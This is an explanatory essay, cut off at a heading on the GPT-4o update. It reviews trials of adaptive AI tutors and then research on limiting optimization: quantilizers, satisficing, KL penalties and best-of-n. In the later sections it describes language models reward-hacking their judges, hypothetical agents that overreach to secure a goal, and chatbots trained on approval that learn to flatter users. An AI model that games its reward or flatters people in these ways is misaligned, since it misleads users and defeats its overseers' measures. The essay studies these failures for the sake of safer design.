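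In the first experiment, everyone saw each item four times. People on the adaptive schedule remembered more than people on fixed schedules, both immediately and after a delay. Whether the fixed gaps were equal or grew longer made no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, Mettler and colleagues tested whether adaptation helped only because the algorithm produced better gaps on average. If so, a builder could copy those gaps into a fixed schedule and get the same benefit. The researchers gave some participants schedules copied from people in the adaptive group, so the average spacing was the same but the timing did not respond to the participants' own answers. These participants remembered less, so the benefit came from matching the schedule to the individual learner and item.

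This is good evidence that fixed timing makes learning less effective when the task is to memorize separate facts. However, two of the three researchers had a commercial interest in the result. Kellman founded the company that holds the patent on such systems, and Mettler worked there. Adaptive timing is also easier than adaptive difficulty to use with a class that moves together. A language teacher can set everyone the same 30 words for Friday and let the software decide when each student practises each word.

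### A clear gain from adaptation in Taipei

The best evidence for adapting the exercises themselves comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two versions of a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Both versions had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until students had made a serious effort. The researchers randomly assigned students to a fixed sequence of practice problems, running from easy to hard within each module, or to a sequence that adapted to them. At the end, everyone took a handwritten exam without digital devices.

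The researchers used a language model to count how many serious attempts each student needed, leaving out resubmissions that only changed the formatting or fixed a typo. Many older programs record only whether each answer is right or wrong, which would not have worked here because students rarely write correct code on the first try, and those who keep going eventually get it right.

The software held a large set of possible learner profiles, each with its own starting level, learning speed and final level. After a student finished a problem, the software gave more weight to the profiles that had predicted the number of attempts well. This is the same kind of update as in Leo's case, with many possibilities instead of two. The software then simulated the next ten problems at each of four difficulty levels and chose the level that best fitted the student's expected progress.

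The software's objective was to match each problem's difficulty to the student's skill, using thresholds that the researchers had chosen by hand. This was a proxy for learning and could have turned out to be a bad one. The software did not directly maximize exam scores, which nobody knew until the course was over.

Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those given the adaptive sequence of problems scored 0.15 SD higher than those given the fixed sequence, averaging about 35.5 points out of 100 compared with about 32. That is a respectable gain by Kraft's benchmarks, and it came from changing only which problems students saw.

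Chung and colleagues also equate the gain of 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, because they assume that students in strong school systems improve by 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a year. Those yearly figures do not come from Python courses, and Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

The result depends somewhat on whom the analysis includes. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, the researchers left out 94 who did not take the exam, 29 whom they suspected of cheating and 154 in their final year. They had a good reason to exclude the final-year students, because technical delays meant the adaptive software had run for only about half of their course. With those students included, the gain falls to 0.116 SD and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

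Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already had some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that beginners benefited more is suggestive but not conclusive. The gain was also larger at less selective schools (0.173 SD) than at more selective ones (0.039 SD).

### Would a harder fixed sequence have done as well?

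Students in the two Taipei groups completed almost exactly the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on each. The Hechinger Report puts the difference at about three minutes per problem, which roughly doubled the practice time per module to an hour. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the extra time accounts for nearly all of the gain. They caution that it may not have caused the gain, since they did not assign practice time at random.

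The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, so a fixed sequence with harder problems might have kept students working longer and produced some of the same benefit. Chung and colleagues tried to rule this out with data from a pilot study in which difficulty varied at random. They found no significant overall effect of difficulty, and signs that harder problems helped only students with previous experience. But the analysis included only 28 students, far too few to settle the question. A good test would add a third group with a harder fixed sequence.

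Earlier trials don't settle it either. Chung and colleagues list three, with 73, 92 and 212 students, that compared adaptive mathematics software with an ordinary easy-to-hard sequence and found no significant gain in test scores. Even in the largest, an effect had to reach roughly 0.27 SD to be statistically significant, so all three could easily have missed a gain like the one in Taipei. Many of the trials that did find a gain compared adaptive software with exercises in random order, which few teachers would choose.

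Still, a builder who chooses a conventional easy-to-hard sequence for beginners should expect them to learn less than with a good adaptive one. The Taipei trial is larger and longer than most of the earlier work, and its fixed sequence was a realistic alternative that experts had prepared.

The chatbot's teaching style mattered much less. Chung and colleagues also randomly assigned students to chatbots that encouraged them to explain their reasoning, gave them repetitive practice or acted like a study partner, and found no meaningful differences in exam scores.

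### Personal feedback against a model answer

Software can give every student the same exercises and still adapt the feedback. In *Effects of AI-generated adaptive feedback on statistical skills and interest in statistics*, Bauer, Richters and colleagues (2025) asked 90 education students to report statistical results in the standard academic format. Some received a language model's comments on their own answers, while the others all saw the same expert solution.

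The personal comments did not significantly improve performance, and students who received them ended up less interested in statistics, a medium-sized effect. Bauer and colleagues suggest that students who compare their work with a model answer feel more in control and more competent, but this has yet to be tested. The experiment had only 90 students, so it could detect only a fairly large difference in performance.

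Whether adaptive feedback helps probably depends on the type of task. There are few correct ways to report a statistical result in a fixed format, so students can find most of their mistakes by comparing their work with a model answer. Bauer and colleagues cite two earlier studies of less clear-cut tasks, in which students judged a simulated case and justified their judgement. Adaptive feedback improved the justifications but not the accuracy of the judgements. A model answer is less helpful for justifications because a student's argument can be good without resembling the expert's.

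### Withholding the answer

The builder of a teaching chatbot can also hold back by not letting it do the student's exercises. A chatbot that solves every problem on request will raise practice scores, but those scores are only a proxy for what students can do on their own.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024; later published in PNAS) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, grades 9 to 11, at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help.

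The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice part. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The third had a version instructed to give hints but not answers. The table gives scores out of 100, with the chatbot groups' scores calculated from the estimated effects.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
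|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group during practice and 17% worse in the exam. The drop in the exam was about 0.2 SD, as large as the gain beginners got from adaptive exercises in Taipei. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did far better than the textbook group during practice and about the same in the exam. Withholding answers therefore prevented the harm but did not help students learn more than they would have with a textbook.

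Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was correct only 51% of the time. But students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it made more mistakes, which suggests that its mistakes were not the main cause of the harm.

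The hint-giving version's instructions, unlike those of the unrestrained version, also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of withholding answers and adding this material. The correct solutions probably also explain why students had higher practice scores with the hint-giving version. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. An unrestrained chatbot today would probably raise practice scores more, and students would have even less reason to work problems out themselves.

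An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI for this task scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher on a test a week later. No one could use AI during either test.

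How students used the chatbot seems to explain much of the difference from Turkey. Of those who used it, 61% mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and 9% mainly had it write for them. The benefit lasted for the first group but faded for the second, though students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The task also differed. A student who asks a chatbot to explain gene editing still has to understand the explanation, whereas a student who asks for the solution to an equation has nothing left to do. Withholding answers therefore seems most useful for practice exercises, where students are supposed to work out the answer themselves.

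It also works only if students can't get the answer from other products, which the builder doesn't control. In Turkey, a teacher and a member of staff made sure nobody opened other websites. At home, a student can photograph the exercise and send it to another chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of logs from the adaptive mathematics platform ALEKS, concludes that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and how much they learn from them.

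### Whether students liked it

Few of these trials included a question about which version students preferred. De Barros and Ganimian did not survey the students in India. Chung and colleagues asked students in Taipei for comments halfway through the course. The students praised the clear explanations and the variety of exercises, and complained about crashes and imprecise answers from the chatbot. The researchers report these comments for the course as a whole, so the comments don't show whether students preferred the adaptive sequence. The extra time students spent on it suggests that it held their attention, but harder problems also take longer.

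In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, students showed more interest after the static feedback. Contractor and Reyes found that students who could use AI enjoyed the task more, rating it 11% higher.

Students can misjudge how much they have learned. In Turkey, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it, although they had not.

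### When a static design is good enough

Students who already know the basics lose little from a fixed sequence. In Taipei, students who knew some Python did equally well with either version, and stronger Dutch students did slightly better without adaptation. Students who were new to a subject or several years behind lost about 0.2 SD in both Taipei and India, which is large by Kraft's standards.

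A builder should therefore look at how widely the students differ in preparation, and at who is least prepared. A selective school with well-prepared students can give everyone the same exercises and keep the class moving together. In a mixed class, the same decision does the most harm to the students who are already behind. Judging by the economics course, adaptation may not help them either unless the software can teach what they missed.

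An intermediate design could give a diagnostic test once, place each student in one of three fixed sequences and then stop adapting. The teacher would keep track of three sets of exercises instead of thirty, and students with large gaps could start further back. Such a program might capture much of the benefit that de Barros and Ganimian found, since much of the difference between their groups lay in the grade level at which students could work. But it would not respond to differences in how fast students learn, and doing so was an important part of the Taipei system.

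## Limiting how hard a system pursues its objective

Teaching software that places students once and then stops adapting makes only limited use of its estimate of their ability. Builders can cap almost any objective in a similar way. A cap gives up part of the score, so it is worthwhile only if that part does little good or does harm. Simple probability theory shows when to expect that.

### Why the top scorer disappoints

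Suppose a system chooses among many options, and each option's proxy score equals its true value plus an error. The builder sees only the score. Across the options, true values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up. The highest of 100 values from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 options scores about 3.5. Its true value is only about 1.8, because true values and errors vary equally, so each accounts on average for half of a high score.

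*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when true values and errors both average zero, the expected true value is the score multiplied by the share of the scores' variance that comes from true value. If true values had a standard deviation of 1 and errors had a standard deviation of 2, that share would be one fifth, and a score of 3.5 would mean an expected true value of 0.7.

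This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The best of 10,000 options scores about 5.4 but is worth about 2.7, so a builder who believed the score would expect too much. Searching more options still improves the result, so the builder would have no reason to limit the search.

### How rare errors wipe out the gain

Now suppose that one option in 1,000 has an enormous error, perhaps because it is gibberish that triggers a flaw in the scoring model. These errors are all at least 50 and vary greatly in size, and the options with them have an average true value of 0. Any such option outscores all the ordinary ones. If the system finds several, it picks the one with the largest error, regardless of that option's true value.

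| Options compared | Score of the winner, ordinary errors only | True value, ordinary errors only | True value, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A search through 10 options has a 1% chance of encountering a huge error, so it does almost as well as before. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 options. With 10,000, the search is practically certain to encounter one, and the system does no better than one that picks at random.

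A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve would predict. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors have a heavy tail and the true values a sufficiently lighter one, raising the required score eventually brings the expected true value back down to the average of all options. If the errors have a light enough tail and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value keeps growing. Both results assume that errors are independent of true value, which the researchers think is probably wrong in practice.

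*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system produces catastrophic outcomes when it pursues almost any fixed objective that judges it only by outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a disaster takes skill. For example, a coding agent acting at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

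Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. They have in mind situations where most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people, so steering hard towards an arbitrary one does great harm. The argument is much weaker for a recipe app, because its failures do little harm.

### Picking at random from the top

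Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that limits optimization and comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. The builder starts with a distribution of actions they trust, such as what people normally do in the same situation. The system ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how common each was in the original distribution.

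In the recipe app from the first section, C is the worst recipe but has the highest score. Without ranking, it made up 2% of what the app showed. With q = 0.5, the app keeps the top-scoring half of its normal output, which consists of C's 2% and 48 of A's 49 percentage points. It therefore shows C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time.

| Setting | Shows A | Shows B | Shows C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
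| q = 1 (no ranking) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| q = 0.02 or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimization works better here than optimizing fully or not at all. The quantilizer's main advantage, though, is that it limits the damage from a flawed proxy even if the builder knows nothing about the flaw.

To prove this, let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the actions below the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1 again. An action it keeps has probability D(a)/q, an action it discards has probability 0, and an action on the borderline has a probability between the two. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q.

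Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden harm of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. The expected hidden harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Replacing each Q(a) with D(a)/q cannot make the sum smaller, and the new sum is 1/q times the expected hidden harm under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

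Suppose a bookkeeping agent imitates human accountants, and one in a million of their actions causes a hidden loss of $1 million, an average of $1 per action. With q = 0.01, the agent's average hidden loss is at most $100 per action. This worst case occurs if all the ruinous actions score in the top 1%, so that the agent chooses one of them once in 10,000 decisions. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might choose a ruinous one every time and lose $1 million per decision.

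No other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, all the hidden harm might come from that one action, and the guarantee would fail. The rule can therefore multiply each action's probability by at most 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by applying the full multiplier to the top-scoring actions.

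### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If the accountants' hidden losses average $10,000 per action, a bound of $1 million offers little protection. A language model that imitates human writing is an obvious source of trusted actions, but it will also imitate people's mistakes and perhaps fictional villains.

The proof also requires that hidden costs never be negative, so no action can bring a hidden gain. Suppose half of an investor's usual trades bring a hidden gain of $1,000 and half a hidden loss of $1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound of 1/q times the average is also zero. But if the proxy ranks the losing trades highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses $1,000 every time.

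Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either plain imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, the real aim was to make a hopping robot move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the fully optimized system leaned until it fell over. In another, the system learned to trap a pinball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical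 guarantee applied only to pinball, so the method's success did not follow the theory closely.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound. Suppose a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, the trusted distribution is a fair coin, and q = 0.5. Each choice can be at most twice as likely as under the coin, but over 20 minutes a particular sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The total expected harm is still at most twice what it would be under the coin if each trade does its own separate harm, but the program could cause a harm that requires a particular combination of trades about a million times as often.

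The builder could rank whole plans instead of single steps, which restores the bound but loses most of the benefit. If a plan has 100 independent steps whose scores are normally distributed, choosing from the top 1% at every step raises the average score by 2.7 standard deviations per step, while choosing from the top 1% of whole plans raises it by only 0.27. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and describes an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent.

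The theory also leaves the choice of q to the builder. In the recipe example, the best value is about 0.5, but calculating it requires knowing the true qualities, which the builder cannot see. A smaller q always raises the proxy score, so the builder will always be tempted to lower it further.

The builder could also cut off the very top. If the app ignored the top 2% of its output and chose from the next 49%, it would always show recipe A. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a LessWrong discussion, explains that this can be the better choice if the proxy becomes unreliable quickly enough at high scores. But the builder has to know roughly where that happens, which the ordinary guarantee doesn't require. Also, if the top 2% had contained an excellent recipe, the app would never have shown it.

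### Stopping at good enough

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that reaches a set standard. It seems the most natural way to limit optimization, and people do it whenever they book the first decent hotel they find. A satisficing recipe app could show any recipe that scores at least 0.6.

The standard needs to be modest, because a demanding one selects for errors almost as strongly as maximizing does. In the earlier example with rare huge errors, those errors account for about 6% of the options that score at least 3, but 83% of those that score at least 5.

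A modest standard does not determine how a system will meet it. MIRI describes the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since delegating to a system that pursues the goal without limit is a very effective way to reach a minimum. A factory system with an order for 1,000 paperclips might make 10,000 and guard them around the clock because it is maximizing the probability that at least 1,000 exist, rather than the number of paperclips.

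A quantilizer partly avoids this problem because it chooses extreme methods at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. If the accountants build an unlimited optimizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. A bare standard lacks this protection because every option that meets it is equally acceptable, including those that no person would consider.

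### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators have tried to build agents that never maximize the main objective. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that is given an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable results on one or more measures, such as buying ten oranges or apples in total for at most €1 each. The agent has to bring the expected result into the range, and a result in the middle is as good as one at the edge.

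Suppose an agent's aspiration is to spend €60 on average, and it can go to a shop where it expects to spend €40 or one where it expects to spend €100. It chooses the first with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third, which averages €60. It then takes €40 or €100 as its new aspiration, depending on the shop, and plans the next step in the same way. Dima and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps each new aspiration achievable will fulfil the original one.

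Usually many courses of action would meet the aspiration, so the agent can choose one action on other grounds, such as caution. The algorithm gives that action as much probability as possible and adds others only as needed to keep the average in range.

This offers a reply to the paperclip objection. The user can include the probability of success among the measures and ask for it to be between 90% and 95%. Guarding the paperclips around the clock would push the probability above that range, so the agent has no reason to do it.

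The reply has gaps, though. The guarantee covers averages, and in the shopping example the agent never actually spends €60. It also covers only the measures that the user thought to include. If several actions fit the aspiration and one of them harms something unlisted, the agent's safety depends on its criteria for caution, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic. The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs, so it may suit a scheduling program but not an assistant that works on the open internet.

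Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, take almost the opposite approach. Their agent maximizes its expected reward nearly all the time, but they make it averse to anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward of −L, a large negative number, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore avoids novel schemes, because it believes they could gain it little and might lose it a great deal.

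For example, suppose L is 99 and the agent earns 0.9. A scheme that should earn 1.0 would add 0.1, but even a 1% chance of −99 would lower its expected reward by about 1.0, so the agent stays with what it knows. When the agent's expected reward falls below a fixed level, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another AI system. It also follows a mentor at random times to learn, with a 10% chance of starting such a period at step 1,000 and a 1% chance at step one million.

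Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that the maximizing part is never the first to trigger an event of a simple, unprecedented kind. For instance, if the mentors never delete the backups, the agent won't either, provided that a short rule can describe the deletion. The proofs concern an idealized agent that no real computer could run exactly, but they suggest that a builder can sometimes limit where a system optimizes without reducing how hard it optimizes.

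### Caps in the training of language models

Developers of language models routinely use rougher versions of these ideas. Their proxy is the *reward model*, a second model that scores replies during training, and they use several methods to limit how hard they optimize for its scores.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the training target with a KL penalty as the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures the model's distance from the reference model. The developer chooses β, and a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference. The model normally receives a score only at the end of a reply, but the penalty applies to each word or part of a word.

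The KL divergence, measured in nats, is calculated by dividing each possible reply's new probability by its old one, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging the results weighted by the new probabilities. If a model used to give two replies equally often, the divergence is 0.37 nats when it now gives one of them 90% of the time and 0.69 nats when it always gives the same one.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the best possible result under such a penalty. Each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). The result depends heavily on β, as it did on q. For the recipes, β = 0.05 makes the app show A 89% of the time, with an average quality of 0.86. With β = 0.005, it shows C 69% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.55.

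In *early stopping*, the developer ends training while the score is still rising, usually because a separate check suggests that the replies are no longer improving.

*Best-of-n sampling* leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n replies, and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. The KL distance is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. If replies are ranked by score on a scale from 0 to 1, with ordinary replies spread evenly along it, an ordinary reply's rank has probability density 1. The highest-scoring of n replies has a rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that second density over the highest-scoring replies, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. Ties between replies make the distance smaller.

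| Replies to choose from | Largest KL distance, in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Best-of-n also has the quantilizer's guarantee. A reply can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so it becomes at most n times as likely as before, and the expected hidden harm is at most n times the original. Choosing the best of 100 is therefore as safe in this sense as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer scores slightly higher, averaging 3.8 in the bell-curve example, compared with 3.5 for best-of-100.

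Finally, developers can bound the reward so that no reply can score above a set maximum. This removes the incentive to look for replies that the reward model overrates by a huge amount. The bound has to apply to each reply separately. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average score fails, because a model can reach that bound with a few absurdly high scores and leave the rest of its replies unchanged. None of these caps improves the reward model itself, and developers must decide separately which signals should go into it.

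### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how the true score changes as a language model is optimized for a proxy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its output the "gold" score. They used this model to label which reply in each pair was better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

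The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-n, the gold score closely followed the formula d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. α describes how quickly the score rises at first, and β (here not the penalty weight) describes how quickly the gains wear off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies, and falls back to its starting value at d = 5.

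This formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still held when tested up to n = 60,000. Training with reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slower decline. Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows extreme optimization with best-of-n but may allow only a modest amount with reinforcement learning, so a builder who changes methods has to choose the limit again.

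The experiments date from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements were used to measure quality. Even without a reward model, these methods still optimize a proxy, because the preference data are only a sample of what people want.

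### Setting the limit from the amount of data

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the best limit depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues have since found one. If the reward model is trained on M comparisons and the builder allows a KL distance of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

Both halves of the rule have an intuitive explanation. If the true scores follow a bell curve, a model that moves K nats from its reference can raise its average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Picking the best of 100 replies moves it 3.6 nats, which allows a gain of at most 2.7 standard deviations, and the actual gain in the score is 2.5. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, so the system cannot gain more than it would by picking the best of those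 2M.

K should therefore grow in proportion to log M. If K is smaller than this, some of the data is wasted, and if it is larger, the system risks pursuing the reward model's errors. For best-of-n, ten times as much data justifies choosing from roughly ten times as many replies, or perhaps only three times as many. The multiple is uncertain because there is a gap between what has been proved possible and what has been ruled out. The achievable gain grows slowly with more data. If it follows the formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

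To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the number of replies, up to 8,192, at which the judge's score peaked. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the judge's choices, the square root of log M still explained about 95%, but log M itself fitted about as well in some cases.

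A builder can use the rule to adjust a limit that already works, but not to set the first limit, because the constants depend on the models and the task. The tests involved choosing among replies that a fixed model had already written, and did not include training a new model or asking people for their preferences.

### Where the caps failed

The KL penalty has a surprisingly weak record in experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given distance but not the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping early did, and stopping early is simpler and takes less compute. They warned that the result might depend on the details of their training set-up.

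*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to score well with a judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model, and had a much larger model assess the results. They tried a penalty weight of zero and four others, from 0.001 to 0.1. In every case, the trained model reward-hacked in a similar way, getting high scores from the judge without giving better answers.

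Under the formula in *GARDO*, if the reference model is equally likely to produce two outputs, the KL penalty cancels out and only the proxy reward determines which one training favors. This suggests that a KL penalty discourages replies the reference model would rarely give but does little about faults that model already has. If the reference model often pads its answers, and the judge scores long answers higher, training can increase the padding with very little added penalty.

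The penalty also fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the average score can then rise a lot with little change to the model. Suppose the reference model writes a certain reply once in a million times, and a flaw in the reward model gives that reply a score of 10,000. If training makes the model write it once in 1,000 times, the average score rises by 10, but the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.006 nats. Choosing the better of two replies can produce a divergence more than 30 times as large. The other 999 replies are no better than before, so the user gains nothing from the higher score.

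The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have such errors. The models' scores for tens of thousands of texts were mostly consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have moved the language model more than 13 nats but raised its average score by less than 0.03. Both reward models were small, however, and the researchers warn that future ones may have heavier tails.

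A penalty can also prevent real improvement. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training on tasks with automatic checkers. In one setting, a penalty weight of 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The checker accepts some wrong answers as well as right ones, and the penalty keeps the model's mixture of the two close to the reference model's. In this setting, training without a penalty improved the mixture. Under other conditions, training worsened it until every accepted answer was wrong, and a strong penalty would have helped. A builder may not know in advance which case applies.

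Some recent methods try to limit optimization more selectively. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a version of best-of-n that lowers the scores of replies unusual for the model, since the reward model is least reliable on those replies. *GARDO* replaces the uniform penalty with an adaptive one that varies between images.

Other developers patch the objective. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that looks for new reward hacks during training and adds a penalty for each one. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, the model could train for longer before its replies got worse, and its final replies were better. Retraining the reward model on the same hacks did not prevent the hacking. Because the penalty system can penalize a hack only after it has appeared in the model's replies, it complements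 a limit on optimization but doesn't replace one.

In early stopping, a second judge, ideally a group of people, rates sample replies at regular intervals, and the developer ends training when the ratings stop rising. The advantage of this method is that the decision to stop depends on the replies themselves rather than on their distance from a reference model. It works only if the ratings are not used in training, because otherwise the second judge becomes part of the proxy.

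## Keeping user approval and engagement signals out of training

Developers can cap how hard they pursue a reward, and they also choose what goes into it. User ratings, return visits and time spent are some of the cheapest signals to include, because a company with a popular chatbot collects them in huge quantities without paying anyone to label data. Leaving them out therefore takes a deliberate decision.

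### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this process in two ways. They can train a reward model to predict users' approval, or they can train directly on the rated replies, making those with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. The direct method doesn't need pairs of replies to compare, so it suits products that usually show one answer at a time.

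Return visits and time spent are harder to use as rewards because they can't be attributed to a single reply. A developer could label each conversation by whether the user came back the next day, train a model to predict that label, and use the prediction as a reward. For time spent, the label could be the number of messages the user went on to send. A chatbot trained this way might become more useful, but it might also learn to end every answer with a question or leave tasks unfinished.

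Suppose Nadia skipped her sister's engagement party because of an old quarrel, and asks a chatbot whether she was right. The table gives invented scores for two replies. The main reward covers everything except approval, and the last three columns show the total reward when approval makes up none, a quarter or half of it.

| Reply | Main reward | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total, no approval | Total, 25% approval | Total, 50% approval |
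|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You probably owe her an apology" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| "You did what was right for you" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once approval makes up more than 40% of the reward. Suppose two teams each propose a change that adds 25 percentage points to approval's share. The honest reply scores higher when the company tests each change separately, but the two changes together push approval's share past 40%, so the flattering reply scores higher when the company combines them.

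User approval can also shape a chatbot through the choice of which version to launch, even if it is kept out of training. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. A company that launched whichever of ten versions brought the most users back would be doing best-of-10 selection on return visits, even if its training data didn't include them. One such choice optimizes for return visits much less strongly than training on them would, but companies update their models often, and the effects of these choices accumulate.

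### The GPT-4o update

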